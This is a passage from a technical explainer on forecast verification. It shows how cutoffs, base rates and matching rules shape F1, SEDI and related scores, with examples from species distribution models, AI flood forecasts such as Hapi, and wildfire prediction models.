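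The mean prediction did badly because most species are absent from most of the world, which pulls the mean close to zero and makes the range too large. The Alberta Biodiversity Monitoring Institute (2025), in *Thresholding species distribution models*, lists a study that found the mean to be about as good as more complex rules, judging by AUC. The two results may not conflict. For calibrated probabilities the mean is the base rate, which is the best cutoff for recall plus specificity, and the AUC of a yes-or-no map is half that sum. F1 punishes the extra false alarms much more. (The Alberta models predict relative abundance, so the argument applies only loosely to them.)

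Dorm and colleagues also used the maps to help a program identify species in photographs by ruling out species that don't occur where the photographer was. Maps cut at 0.5 reduced the program's accuracy from 75.4% to 52.7%, because they showed most species as absent nearly everywhere. Using the predictions without a cutoff instead raised it to 81.6%.

### Choosing a species list for each site

In *How to Optimize Multispecies Set Predictions in Presence–Absence Modeling?*, Gigot-Léandri, Morand and colleagues (2026) avoid tuning a cutoff. They start from the probabilities of all species at a site and look for the species list with the best expected score. They compute F1 for each site by comparing this list with the species surveyors found there, then average over sites.

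With 5,016 plant species there are 2^5016 possible lists, far too many to check. But if species occur independently, swapping a listed species for a more likely one can't lower the expected score. The best list is therefore always the k most likely species for some k, and the method, MaxExp, only has to find k:

1. Sort the species from most to least likely.
2. For each k, compute the chance of every possible number of hits among the top k and of misses among the rest. Adding one species at a time makes this fast. The chance of three hits among five species, for example, is the chance of two hits among the first four times the chance that the fifth is present, plus the chance of three hits among the first four times the chance that the fifth is absent.
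3. Average the score over all these combinations of hits and misses.
4. Keep the k with the highest average.

Two imaginary reefs have three possible species each. On the poor reef, the species have probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 of being present. If we list only the first species, F1 is zero when it is absent. When it is present, F1 is 1 if both others are absent (probability 0.54), 2/3 if one is present (0.42) and 1/2 if both are (0.04), which averages 0.84. The overall average is 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.504.

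| Expected F1 | Top species | Top two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reef (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.504 | **0.573** | 0.484 |
| Rich reef (0.95, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.595 | **0.871** | 0.840 |

A species with a probability of 0.4 is on the list for the poor reef but not for the rich one. This is the half-F1 rule from the worked example, with a different cutoff at each site. An earlier algorithm by Ye and colleagues does this for F-scores, and MaxExp extends it to any score that rises with correct forecasts and falls with errors, including TSS.

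Gigot-Léandri and colleagues tested it on plants in Europe, reef fish in Australia and birds in the northeastern United States. The table gives the average F1 per site.

| | Plants | Reef fish | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of species | 5,016 | 1,796 | 27 |
| 0.5 for all species | 0.259 | 0.292 | 0.645 |
| One cutoff per species, matching its prevalence in training data | 0.305 | 0.293 | 0.660 |
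| One cutoff for all, tuned on training data | 0.332 | 0.360 | 0.707 |
| One cutoff for all, tuned on validation data | 0.334 | **0.376** | 0.704 |
| MaxExp | **0.343** | 0.373 | **0.713** |

MaxExp's gain over a single tuned cutoff is small. It is statistically significant for the plants but not for the birds, and for the fish the cutoff tuned on validation data is slightly ahead, including on F2 (0.507 to 0.499). The tuned cutoff used extra surveys that MaxExp didn't, and the researchers suggest using such surveys to recalibrate the model before applying MaxExp. The gain over prevalence-matching cutoffs is larger, from 0.04 to 0.08, but those cutoffs are chosen to get each species' range size right, not to maximize F1 per site.

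The choice of score changes the ranges too. For the plants, lists that maximise F2 put species, especially rare ones, at more sites than lists that maximise F1. Lists that maximise TSS put them at roughly ten times as many sites.

### Why tuning on the test data makes scores too high

MaxExp does not use the test data to choose a cutoff. Tuning a cutoff on the test data and then scoring it on the same data gives a score that is too high, because some of the success is luck.

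Suppose a calibrated model gives two species the same forecasts: a probability of 0.5 at four sites, 0.25 at eight, and zero elsewhere. On average, each species will be at two of the four sites and two of the eight. By chance, species 1 is at more than two of the four likelier sites and species 2 is at fewer.

| | Present at the 0.5 sites | Present at the 0.25 sites | F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 | F1 at a cutoff of 0.25 |
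|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 8 | **0.75** | 0.50 |
| Species 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 0.25 | **0.50** |
| Mean | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one cutoff for both species, the mean F1 is 0.50 whichever cutoff we choose. Picking the better cutoff for each species after seeing the outcomes raises the mean to 0.625, although the forecast probabilities are the same. The chosen cutoffs would have no advantage on a new set of surveys.

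This outcome is somewhat lucky. Averaged over every possible outcome, either cutoff alone gives an F1 of 0.49, and picking the better one afterwards gives 0.57. The extra 0.08 comes entirely from choosing the cutoff on the test data. With ten times as many sites of each kind, it would be about 0.03, because luck tends to even out over more sites. Tuning on the test data therefore inflates F1 most for rare species, and trying more cutoffs inflates it further.

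Real surveys often record a species at only a few sites. White fir grew at about 44 of the 386 Utah sites. The boosted trees model correctly predicted about 25 of them at a cutoff of 0.3 and 15 at 0.5, so different results at a handful of sites could change which cutoff looks best.

Dorm and colleagues' test was much larger. When they tuned each species' cutoff on all cells and scored it on the same cells, the average F1 was 66.4. Tuning on a random 10% and scoring on the rest gave 66.2, and tuning on 1% gave 63.7. With two million cells, tuning and scoring on the same data inflates F1 very little. But even 1% is about 20,000 cells, more than anyone could survey for each species, so Dorm and colleagues treat the per-species optimum as an upper bound rather than a method.

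### One cutoff per species against one for all

Separate cutoffs for each species can also bring a real gain because, by the half-F1 rule, the best cutoff is usually lower for species that are harder to predict. Suppose one species has the probabilities of the 10,000-cell map and a rarer one has only the cells from that map with probabilities of 0.15 or lower.

| Cutoff | F1, common species | F1, rare species | Mean |
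|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for both | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 for both | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 for the common species, 0.15 for the rare one | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Every probability in this example is exactly right and the gain would hold up on new data, but it comes from the cutoffs rather than the model. If a paper uses one cutoff per species for its new model and a single cutoff for an older one, the new model can score higher even if both predict identical probabilities. Separate cutoffs also partly correct a model whose probabilities are too high for some species and too low for others.

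With real data, the gain depends on how many surveys are available for tuning. In a supplementary test, Gigot-Léandri and colleagues averaged F1 over species instead of sites.

| | Plants | Reef fish | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all, tuned on training data | 0.087 | 0.072 | 0.645 |
| One per species, tuned on training data | 0.086 | 0.052 | **0.673** |
| One cutoff for all, tuned on validation data | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.638 |
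| One per species, tuned on validation data | 0.092 | **0.089** | 0.652 |
| MaxExp | **0.103** | 0.073 | 0.663 |

Separate cutoffs tuned on validation data always helped, though only by 0.003 to 0.014. For the fish, separate cutoffs did much worse when tuned on the training data. A model usually fits the surveys it learned from better than new ones, so cutoffs that work on the training data can be wrong elsewhere. Setting 1,796 cutoffs, many of them from few presences, also makes it easy to fit noise.

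### Giving each model the same tuning

A fair comparison gives each model the same number of cutoffs to tune, the same score to maximise and the same tuning data, which should be separate from the training and test data. Neighbouring sites should stay together when researchers divide the data, as in the reef fish study, where all surveys of a location went into the same part. Otherwise, a cutoff can score better because it was tuned on sites next to the test sites. Even when neighbouring sites are kept together, the cutoff may not suit a different year.

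Both kinds of cutoff also need an equally fine search. Dorm and colleagues picked the single best cutoff from 20 evenly spaced values, but for the per-species upper bound they tried every value the model had predicted. The best single cutoff was about 0.1, near the bottom of the grid, where the 20 values are far apart relative to the predictions. Some of the gap between 55.2 and 67.2 may therefore come from the coarser search. An easy fix is to space the candidates by the share of cells they turn into "yes", such as the top 1%, 2% and 5%, so that a model with low probabilities gets as many useful candidates as one with high probabilities.

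A separate cutoff for a species with very few presences will mostly reflect noise. For those species, researchers could use a shared cutoff, or calibrate the probabilities and derive the species list with MaxExp, as long as they do the same for every model. It also helps to report each model's results under both shared and separate cutoffs, because a lead that appears only when the models are treated differently comes from the tuning.

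Another option is to compare the models without a cutoff. Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019), in *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, recommend this measure for rare species. In their simulations, extending the map to more places beyond a species' range affected the area under the ROC curve but not the area under the precision–recall curve. They caution that values of the latter are not comparable across datasets. Like other measures of discrimination, it doesn't show whether a published cutoff of 0.5 is a good one.

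## Flood forecasts: why F1 falls as events get rarer

We can't directly compare F1 scores from datasets with different base rates. This applies even to the same rivers on the same days if the definition of a flood changes. Hydrologists usually define floods by return period, as with the 100-year flow. Floods with shorter return periods are more common, and a river has a two-in-three chance of exceeding its 1.5-year flow in any given year. Researchers often score one set of forecasts at several return periods, which is a sweep over the event threshold. F1 usually falls steeply as the floods get rarer, and much of that fall follows mathematically from the lower base rate.

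### How the base rate enters precision

Call the base rate p, recall r and the false alarm rate f (the share of non-events that the forecast had as "yes"). Hits then make up a share pr of all forecasts, and false alarms a share (1 − p)f. So

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a forecast has a recall of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.01. The table shows the results for a million forecasts, each for one cell on one day, as the event gets rarer.

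| Base rate | Events | Hits | False alarms | Precision | F1 | F1 of "always yes" | Best F1 at any cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 60,000 | 9,000 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 6,000 | 9,900 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 600 | 9,990 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.27 |

The forecast separates events from non-events equally well in all three rows. Hits fall a hundredfold from the first row to the last because there are fewer events to hit, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. (For the same reason, a test set with an artificially high share of events makes precision look too good.)

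A forecaster could respond to rarer events with a stricter cutoff. The last column shows the best F1 any cutoff could achieve if the evidence follows the equal bell curves of the tornado example, with a d′ of 2.6 for this forecast. The best F1 still drops from 0.75 to 0.27.

Always forecasting "yes" gives a recall of 1, a precision of p and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). Any useful forecast should beat this floor, which belongs next to every published F1. An F1 of 0.10 looks poor on its own but is well above a floor of 0.002. However, the floor only shows whether a forecast is better than none. Dividing F1 by it doesn't measure skill fairly, because the ratio rises from 4 to 52 in the table while discrimination stays the same.

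### Hapi against GloFAS and persistence

*Hapi* (Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI model of the same name on rivers across the contiguous United States. The model is a transformer, a type of neural network, and forecasts river flow, runoff, snow and soil wetness in cells about 5 km wide. It uses maps of the previous two days to predict a map of the next day, then uses its own output to extend the forecast to 48 and 72 hours. The researchers trained it on data from 2005 to 2022 and tested it on 302 forecasts at each lead time in 2024.

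They compared it with the operational forecast of the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a physical model run for the European Union's Copernicus programme, and with persistence, which assumes that the latest known flow will continue. All of these give a single flow for each cell instead of a probability. A cell is a "yes" if that flow reaches the return level, so the event threshold is also the cutoff.

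| F1 | Lead time | 1.5-year | 5-year | 20-year | 100-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hapi | 24 h | **0.885** | **0.786** | **0.612** | 0.468 |
| GloFAS | 24 h | 0.773 | 0.584 | 0.396 | 0.264 |
| Persistence | 24 h | 0.836 | 0.709 | 0.562 | **0.470** |
| Hapi | 48 h | **0.833** | **0.691** | **0.460** | **0.269** |
| GloFAS | 48 h | 0.747 | 0.535 | 0.333 | 0.191 |
| Persistence | 48 h | 0.726 | 0.544 | 0.353 | 0.233 |
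| Hapi | 72 h | **0.800** | **0.638** | **0.391** | **0.208** |
| GloFAS | 72 h | 0.720 | 0.493 | 0.277 | 0.134 |
| Persistence | 72 h | 0.653 | 0.447 | 0.256 | 0.140 |

Each column can be used to compare models, but a row does not show how much worse Hapi is at forecasting rare floods. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the rows this way and use F1 only to compare models at the same return period. The next table uses the 72-hour forecasts to show why. Persistence is omitted because its precision and recall both equal its F1.

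| Return period | Base rate | F1 of "always yes" | Hapi precision | Hapi recall | GloFAS precision | GloFAS recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 1.9% | 0.037 | 0.827 | 0.775 | 0.727 | 0.714 |
| 5 years | 0.17% | 0.003 | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| 20 years | 0.030% | 0.0006 | 0.413 | 0.371 | 0.274 | 0.280 |
| 100 years | 0.009% | 0.0002 | 0.208 | 0.209 | 0.127 | 0.142 |

From the first row to the last, the base rate falls by a factor of about 220 while the return period lengthens by a factor of only 67, probably because rivers stay above a low threshold for longer once they cross it. The return period alone doesn't give the daily base rate, so calculating the floor requires counting the events.

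Zhang and colleagues chose F1 partly because it doesn't require specifying how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. But as the worked example showed, F1 sets this ratio implicitly, and the ratio changes with the score. At Hapi's 72-hour scores, one miss counts as much as 1.5 false alarms for 1.5-year floods and almost nine for 100-year floods.

Hapi had the highest F1 in 20 of the 21 combinations of lead time and return period tested. Its advantage over GloFAS was significant in 18 combinations and its advantage over persistence in 14, based on resampling 30-day blocks and correcting for the 21 comparisons. At 72 hours, its advantage for 50-year and 100-year floods was not significant over either. A second AI model, RiverMamba, scored lower overall but did better for the rarest floods on large rivers. Its F1 there for 100-year floods at 72 hours was 0.131, against 0.013 for Hapi.

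The comparison with GloFAS also favored Hapi, which received the weather that actually occurred over the forecast period, as reconstructed in the ERA5-Land dataset, while GloFAS had to rely on weather forecasts. To see how much this mattered, the researchers multiplied the rainfall on the second and third days by random factors. With moderate noise (typically changing rainfall by −39% to +65%), Hapi's 48-hour F1 for 1.5-year floods fell from 0.83 to 0.80. For 100-year floods it fell from 0.27 to 0.17, below both GloFAS and persistence. The noise doesn't imitate the errors of a real weather forecast, but the drop suggests that Hapi's lead for rare floods might not hold in operational use.

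The "truth" in these tables is also a reconstruction, the GloFAS reanalysis, in which the physical model computes past flows from past weather. Hapi was trained to reproduce it, so the F1 scores above mostly measure agreement with another model. At 24 hours, Hapi's median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency across grid cells was 0.90 against the reanalysis (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always forecasting the average flow). Against 3,881 real river gauges, Hapi's median was 0.16, still higher than GloFAS's 0.08.

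### Whose 100-year flood?

The flow that counts as a 100-year flood depends on the record used. Zhang and colleagues used the return levels that GloFAS publishes for each cell. GloFAS estimates them by fitting a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for yearly maxima, to the highest flow of each year from 1979 to 2022 in its reanalysis. Even the 100-year level is an extrapolation well beyond those 44 years of data, and the paper reports results for 200-year and 500-year floods in an appendix.

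They applied the same flow threshold to all the models and to the reference. This tests whether a model gets the size of a flood right, but a model whose flows are always somewhat too low will miss floods even when it correctly predicts a rise in flow.

The alternative is to give each model its own threshold. Suppose a river's 100-year flow is 1,000 cubic metres per second at the gauge but only 700 in a model's simulation of past decades. A forecast of 720 counts as a "yes" because it exceeds the model's 100-year flow. This corrects for a model that ranks days well but makes its peaks too low or too high, much as Munim and colleagues corrected predicted storm intensities. It doesn't help an engineer who needs to know whether the river will reach 1,000 cubic metres per second, the flow that would overtop a particular levee.

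*AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) sets separate flood thresholds for observations and for a global flood model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The model's thresholds are return levels fitted to the yearly maxima it simulated for 1980 to 2024, and the observed thresholds come from gauge records. When forecast and observed floods had to fall on the same day, the model's precision was at least 0.85 for return periods of up to five years and reached 1.00 for rarer floods. This seems to contradict the rule that precision falls as events get rarer. The paper attributes it to the model's tendency to underestimate peaks, which means the model seldom forecasts a rare flood but is usually right when it does. High precision for rare floods therefore means little unless we also know the recall.

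Setting a separate threshold for each model requires a long, consistent simulation from that model. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) gives return levels for a European reanalysis and for gauges, but not for its machine-learning forecasts, because there was no long archive of past forecasts to fit them to.

Google's earlier global model also had its own thresholds. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compared it with GloFAS at thousands of gauges and counted a hit if the modelled and observed flows crossed their respective thresholds within two days of each other. For 2-year floods, the AI model had the higher F1 at 70% of gauges. Its precision for 5-year floods was about the same as that of GloFAS for 1-year floods, and its recall was better. Comparing scores across return periods is normally unfair,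 but here the AI model was at a disadvantage because its event was rarer, so the result strengthens the case for it.

### SEDI, a score for comparing across rarity

To compare skill across return periods, we need a score that leaves out the base rate. Recall is calculated only from events and the false alarm rate only from non-events, so neither depends directly on how common events are. Their difference, which ecologists call the true skill statistic and meteorologists call the Peirce score, is 0.59 in every row of this section's first table. For this reason, *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) uses it as the main yes-or-no score for strong wind and heavy rain in southeastern France and puts CSI in an appendix.

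For very rare events, however, false alarms hardly affect the Peirce score. About four in five of Hapi's 72-hour forecasts of 100-year floods were false alarms, but because almost every cell is dry, the false alarm rate was only 0.00007. The Peirce score is therefore 0.21, the same as the recall. Anyone tuning for this score would warn far more often. The forecast in the first table would reach its best Peirce score at a recall of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.10. At a base rate of 0.1%, that means about 110 warnings for every flood correctly forecast.

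The symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), which Ferro and Stephenson proposed in 2011, uses logarithms so that tiny rates still matter:

SEDI = [ln f − ln r − ln(1 − f) + ln(1 − r)] / [ln f + ln r + ln(1 − f) + ln(1 − r)]

SEDI ranges from −1 to 1. Random forecasts score 0 because their recall equals their false alarm rate. With a recall of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, SEDI is 0.83 at any base rate. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.001 raises SEDI to 0.88, but raises the Peirce score only from 0.59 to 0.60.

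Hapi's SEDI at 72 hours falls from 0.931 for 1.5-year floods to 0.724 for 100-year floods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Hapi is less skilful at rarer floods. They are probably right, but SEDI still depends on the cutoff, and a forecaster who wants to limit false alarms has to use a stricter cutoff as events get rarer.

Under the bell-curve model, Hapi's recall and false alarm rate imply a d′ of about 3.5 for 1.5-year floods and 3.0 for 100-year floods. If d′ had stayed at 3.5 and Hapi had still forecast about as many 100-year floods as occurred, its F1 for them would have been about 0.35 and its SEDI about 0.82. On this rough estimate, rarity alone explains about three quarters of the fall in F1 and just over half of the fall in SEDI. The rest would be a real loss of discrimination, though the split depends on the assumption that the two bell curves have equal spreads.

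The cutoff can also change which model SEDI ranks first. For 20-year floods at 24 hours, Hapi has the higher F1 (0.612 against 0.562), but persistence has the higher SEDI. Hapi forecast three quarters as many floods as occurred, so its precision was high and its recall low, while persistence forecast about as many as occurred. Scoring both with equal numbers of "yes" forecasts would show which one better separates floods from non-floods.

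Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts*, ran a similar sweep for heavy rain. They raised the event threshold from the 80th to the 99th percentile of daily rain in each cell and scored forecasts five days ahead. These are the results for GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind:

| Score | 80th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
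| Accuracy (1 minus the Brier score) | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| SEDI | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| ROC skill score (twice the AUC, minus 1) | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Accuracy improves because non-events become more common. By definition, about 20% of days exceed the first threshold and 1% exceed the second, so never forecasting heavy rain would give an accuracy of about 0.80 at the first and 0.99 at the second. GraphCast's accuracy was slightly better than this at the first threshold and slightly worse at the second. Zhao and colleagues reject scores that improve as events get rarer, since rarer events are usually harder to predict.

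They recommend the ROC skill score because it works for both probabilities and single-valued forecasts, but the comparison between the two isn't equal. In the same sweep, the score for the European centre's ensemble of 50 forecasts fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, while the score for its single high-resolution forecast fell from 0.46 to 0.24. An ensemble gives probabilities, so its score can include every cutoff. A single forecast has only one cutoff, so its ROC skill score equals its Peirce score. Part of the gap therefore comes from the number of cutoffs available.

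### The appeal and the cost of equitable scores

The Peirce score is equitable, meaning that every constant forecast has the same expected score, zero. Under F1, "always yes" scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the base rate, and "always no" scores zero. An equitable score's baseline doesn't change with the base rate, and forecasters can't gain by always predicting the most common category. Meteorologists have particularly valued equitability when there are several categories and no agreed rule for converting probabilities into one of them.

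But the floor stays fixed only because the Peirce score measures every forecast against the local climate. As with species maps, the best cutoff for this score is the base rate, so "yes" means "more likely than usual". In the Hapi test, a cell with a 1% chance of flooding would be a "no" for a 1.5-year flood (base rate 1.9%) and a "yes" for a 100-year flood (base rate 0.009%).

Taggart and Loveday proved in August 2026 that a similar rule holds for many equitable scores, including SEEPS, the rain score described earlier. When a forecast's cumulative probability curve crosses the climate's curve only once, from below to above, the best single forecast is the amount where they cross. Exceeding any smaller amount is at least as likely as usual, and exceeding any larger amount is no more likely than usual.

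Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance of a dry day, 50% of light rain and 10% of heavy rain. The best forecast under SEEPS depends on where this happens:

| Share of days that are normally dry | Best category under SEEPS |
|---|---|
| 30% | Dry |
| 50% | Light rain |
| 80% | Heavy rain |

In the driest place, the forecaster should predict heavy rain even though its chance is only 10%, because the usual chance there is even lower. In the wettest place, the best forecast is "dry" even though rain is more likely than not.

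Taggart and Loveday also considered a system of showers that crosses nine places, from a desert where it rains on 10% of days to a rainforest where it rains on 90%. In each place, the forecaster expects a 65% chance of rain, a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm, and 2.9 mm on average. Under one equitable score, the best forecast is 11.6 mm in the desert and zero in the rainforest, although the forecaster expects the same rain in both.

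Supporters have argued that equitable scores discourage bias, so that forecasters predict each kind of weather about as often as it occurs. Taggart and Loveday tested this with perfectly calibrated forecasts of a temperature-like quantity. Forecasts of the average varied too little from day to day, as critics of ordinary scores had feared, but the forecasts that did best under equitable scores varied too much. Forecasts of the average came closer to the observed distribution, whether the quantity was hard or easier to predict.

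SEEPS does make it hard to improve the score of a finished set of forecasts by changing their categories. Relabelling some "light rain" forecasts as "dry", for example, improves the score only if light rain followed the "light rain" forecasts less often than it occurs in general. But this does not protect against developers tuning a model to produce too much rain in dry places and too little in wet ones.

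For single-valued rain forecasts, Taggart and Loveday suggest scores that a forecaster optimises by reporting the expected amount, such as the squared error or a version of FIRM. Expected amounts depend only on the coming weather, so users can interpret them without knowing the local climate. The expected rain over a river catchment is also the sum of the expected rain in its parts, which is not generally true of the forecasts that optimise equitable scores.

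## Wildfire maps: when near misses count

Published F1 scores for wildfire forecasts range from almost zero to 0.90. Rare fires lower F1 just as rare floods do, but much of the spread comes from how researchers set up the test. They choose how close a forecast must be to a fire to count as a hit (the matching rule), which fire-free cells to include, and which year to tune the cutoff on. *Trustworthy Data-Driven Wildfire Risk Prediction and Understanding in Western Canada* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the 0.90, for a model tested on the 2023 and 2024 fire seasons. *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?*, by a different team (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), reports scores below 0.01. Some of those forecasts score about 0.6 under a more generous matching rule.

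### Three scores for the same forecasts

The second team built WildFire-FM, a model that forecasts where satellites will detect fire in and around California 12 hours later. Its inputs are weather, vegetation, housing density and population. The researchers trained it on June to August 2024, tuned it on September and tested it on October. The test has 120 maps, four a day. Each map has 67,375 cells, each 5 km wide, and covers about four times the area of California, so it must include a lot of sea and neighbouring states.

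The researchers compared WildFire-FM with ten general models. Most are weather models, such as Pangu-Weather and Aurora, while AlphaEarth summarises satellite data about the land surface. None was designed for fires, so the researchers trained a small add-on for each model, called a head, to turn its internal features into a fire score for every cell.

They then kept each model's forecasts and cutoff fixed and changed only the matching rule:

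- Exact: a "yes" is a hit only if there is a fire in that cell at that time.
- Tolerated: a fire within eight cells (40 km) at the same time is enough.
- Union: the fire can also be up to three time steps (18 hours) earlier or later.

The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The last column is the share of all cells that each model flagged, meaning forecast as "yes".

| Model | Exact | Tolerated | Union | Cells flagged |
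|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | **2.06** | 29.4 | 37.4 | 0.07% |
| WildFire-FM | 0.45 | 29.7 | 59.1 | 1.7% |
| FuXi | 0.38 | 21.0 | 37.3 | 0.45% |
| ClimaX | 0.35 | **29.8** | **60.2** | 5.7% |
| FourCastNet | 0.28 | 19.5 | 40.1 | 1.5% |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.28 | 17.1 | 35.6 | 1.1% |
| FengWu | 0.26 | 12.0 | 24.1 | 0.43% |
| DLWP | 0.17 | 14.9 | 28.2 | 4.3% |
| Aurora | 0.07 | 8.5 | 23.1 | 56% |
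| StormCast | 0.06 | 8.2 | 22.4 | 61% |
| Prithvi-WxC | 0.06 | 7.2 | 20.2 | 62% |

WildFire-FM's F1 rises 130-fold from the first column to the third, although its forecasts don't change. AlphaEarth has more than four times the F1 of any other model under exact matching, but it is third under the tolerated rule and fourth under the union rule. The top three models are effectively tied under the tolerated rule, because their scores are within 0.3 points of each other and AlphaEarth's score has a standard deviation of 6 points between training runs. The gap of more than 20 points under the union rule is harder to attribute to chance.

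The area scored also matters. When the researchers scored only the 5% of cells with the most fires in the training months, AlphaEarth led under the tolerated rule as well, with 42.9% against 39.3% for WildFire-FM. In a separate task, forecasting fire spread, a tolerance of four cells raised WildFire-FM's F1 from 38% to 81%, but only Pangu-Weather and AlphaEarth changed rank, swapping seventh and eighth place.

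Xu and colleagues conclude that a paper on wildfire forecasts must state and justify its matching rule, because the rule can determine whether a model looks usable. The right tolerance depends on the user. A forecast that is 40 km off may still help an agency decide where to station aircraft, but it is little help in deciding which village to evacuate.

### The double penalty

If a model flags the cell next to a fire but not the burning cell itself, exact matching counts one false alarm and one miss, while a model that flagged nothing would get only the miss. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it gives smooth maps an advantage over detailed ones.

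For example, a forecaster knows that a fire will start in one of five neighbouring cells along a road, each equally likely. If the forecaster gives the middle cell a probability of 1 and the others 0, the squared errors along the road total 1.6 on average. The total would be 1.0 with a probability of 0 everywhere, and 0.8 with 0.2 in each cell. The last map rightly gets the best Brier score, since 0.2 is the true probability. But a developer who trains a model to minimise squared error will get blurred maps for the same reason, even if users wanted realistic-looking fires.

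Yes-or-no maps have a similar problem. The next table gives scores for three of them over many such fires. Under the tolerated rule, a fire within four cells counts as a match. The last column gives a neighbourhood score.

| Cells flagged | Exact F1 | Tolerated F1 | Fractions skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle cell | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| All five cells | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| The five, plus four on each side | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

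Exact F1 is higher for the map with five flagged cells than for the map with one. Tolerated F1 is the same for both, and it is still 0.82 for a map that flags 13 cells for every fire.

The fractions skill score, which Roberts and Lean proposed for rain forecasts in 2008, compares how many cells are flagged and how many burn in each neighbourhood. For a window centred on each cell in turn, let F be the share of cells in the window that the map flags and O the share that burn. Then, summing over all windows,

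FSS = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / (ΣF² + ΣO²)

A perfect map scores 1, and a map whose flagged cells are never in the same window as a fire scores 0. If the window is a single cell, the score equals F1. Evaluators usually widen the window step by step. They treat the size at which the score passes 0.5 plus half the base rate as the smallest scale at which the forecast is useful.

The table uses a window of nine cells. The map with one flagged cell already scores 0.60 with a window of three. The map with five flagged cells never gets above 0.39, however wide the window, because it always flags five times as many cells as burn. That makes the fractions skill score much better than tolerated F1 at detecting over-forecasting. It still doesn't suit every user, because a crew that can watch all five cells would be better off with the five-cell map, which catches every fire.

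### What a tolerant rule can hide

In the California study, Aurora, StormCast and Prithvi-WxC each flagged more than half of all cells. Under the union rule they scored 20% to 23%, about the same as FengWu, which flagged less than 0.5%. A map with "yes" everywhere would probably score around 20%. Counting near misses raises the score of such a map, so a tolerant F1 should be reported with the F1 of "always yes" under the same rule.

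The low exact scores of those three models also give a rough idea of how rare the fires were. If a map flags cells at random, and flags far more cells than burn, its exact F1 is about twice the base rate. An F1 of 0.06% therefore suggests a base rate of at most about 0.03%, or roughly 2,000 of the 8 million test cells.

WildFire-FM flagged about 136,000 cells. If each burning cell could count for only one hit, its F1 could not exceed 3%. It reaches 59% because one burning cell can make every flagged cell within 40 km count as a hit, up to 289 cells on one map. The union rule extends this to neighbouring time steps. The researchers also trained WildFire-FM on fires that they had enlarged by two cells, which encourages broad forecasts. The scoring rule could limit the effect by letting each burning cell confirm only one "yes". It would then tolerate errors in position without rewarding extra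 cells.

### Choosing a variant by one score and judging it by another

The researchers trained five kinds of head for each model, from one that ignores its input to small neural networks. They picked the best head once by area under the precision–recall curve and once by F1, then measured how much lower F1 was with the first method.

| Model | Loss in tolerated or union F1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
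| AlphaEarth | 17.2 |
| Aurora | 9.9 |
| WildFire-FM | 8.8 |
| ClimaX | 0.1 |
| The other seven | 0 |

The zeros are weak evidence for the area under the curve, because many heads had an F1 of zero and choosing between them made no difference. The losses also vary a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points for Aurora.

Under exact matching, no model lost more than 0.02 points, so the problem seems to come more from the change of matching rule than from the area under the curve. Researchers normally compute this area cell by cell, with no credit for near misses, so it can favour a different head from an F1 score that allows a tolerance. A developer whose model will be scored with a 40 km tolerance should use the same tolerance when choosing the head.

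In one appendix of the paper, the researchers say they chose the cutoff to maximise exact F1 on the September data, but in another they say they maximised union F1. If the first is correct, all the tolerant scores come from cutoffs chosen for a different scoring rule, and some models could score higher with their best cutoff under the tolerant rule.

### Balanced test sets

The California test at least included every cell. Many wildfire studies test on samples in which fires are far more common than in the real landscape, which inflates precision.

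In *Quantum-Assisted Optimization Guided by Machine-Learned Risk Maps for Aerial Surveillance Routing*, Lauwerier, Vieloszynski and colleagues (2026) plan drone patrols over Québec with a model that predicts which cells will have a fire the next day. Each cell spans 0.25°, or about 28 km from north to south. They tested the model at a cutoff of 0.5, first on a balanced sample from 2021 and then on every cell and day of that year's fire season.

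| | Balanced sample | All of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with fire | 575 | 575 |
| Cells without fire | 575 | 379,137 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Precision | 0.77 | about 0.005 |
| F1 | 0.79 | about 0.01 |

The paper rounds the full-year precision to 0. The model's accuracy of 0.73 implies about 480 hits and 100,000 false alarms. On an average day, the model flagged about 380 of 1,396 cells and caught fewer than two fires. Lauwerier and colleagues argue that high recall still makes the model valuable for a safety-first strategy, but high recall is easy to get when a map flags more than a quarter of the province.

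They also trained the model on a balanced sample, with all 4,911 fires from 2010 to 2020 and an equal number of fire-free cells out of about 4.2 million. This makes its probabilities much too high. If the model is calibrated on its training sample, the odds it gives (the probability of a fire divided by the probability of no fire) are about 850 times the real odds.

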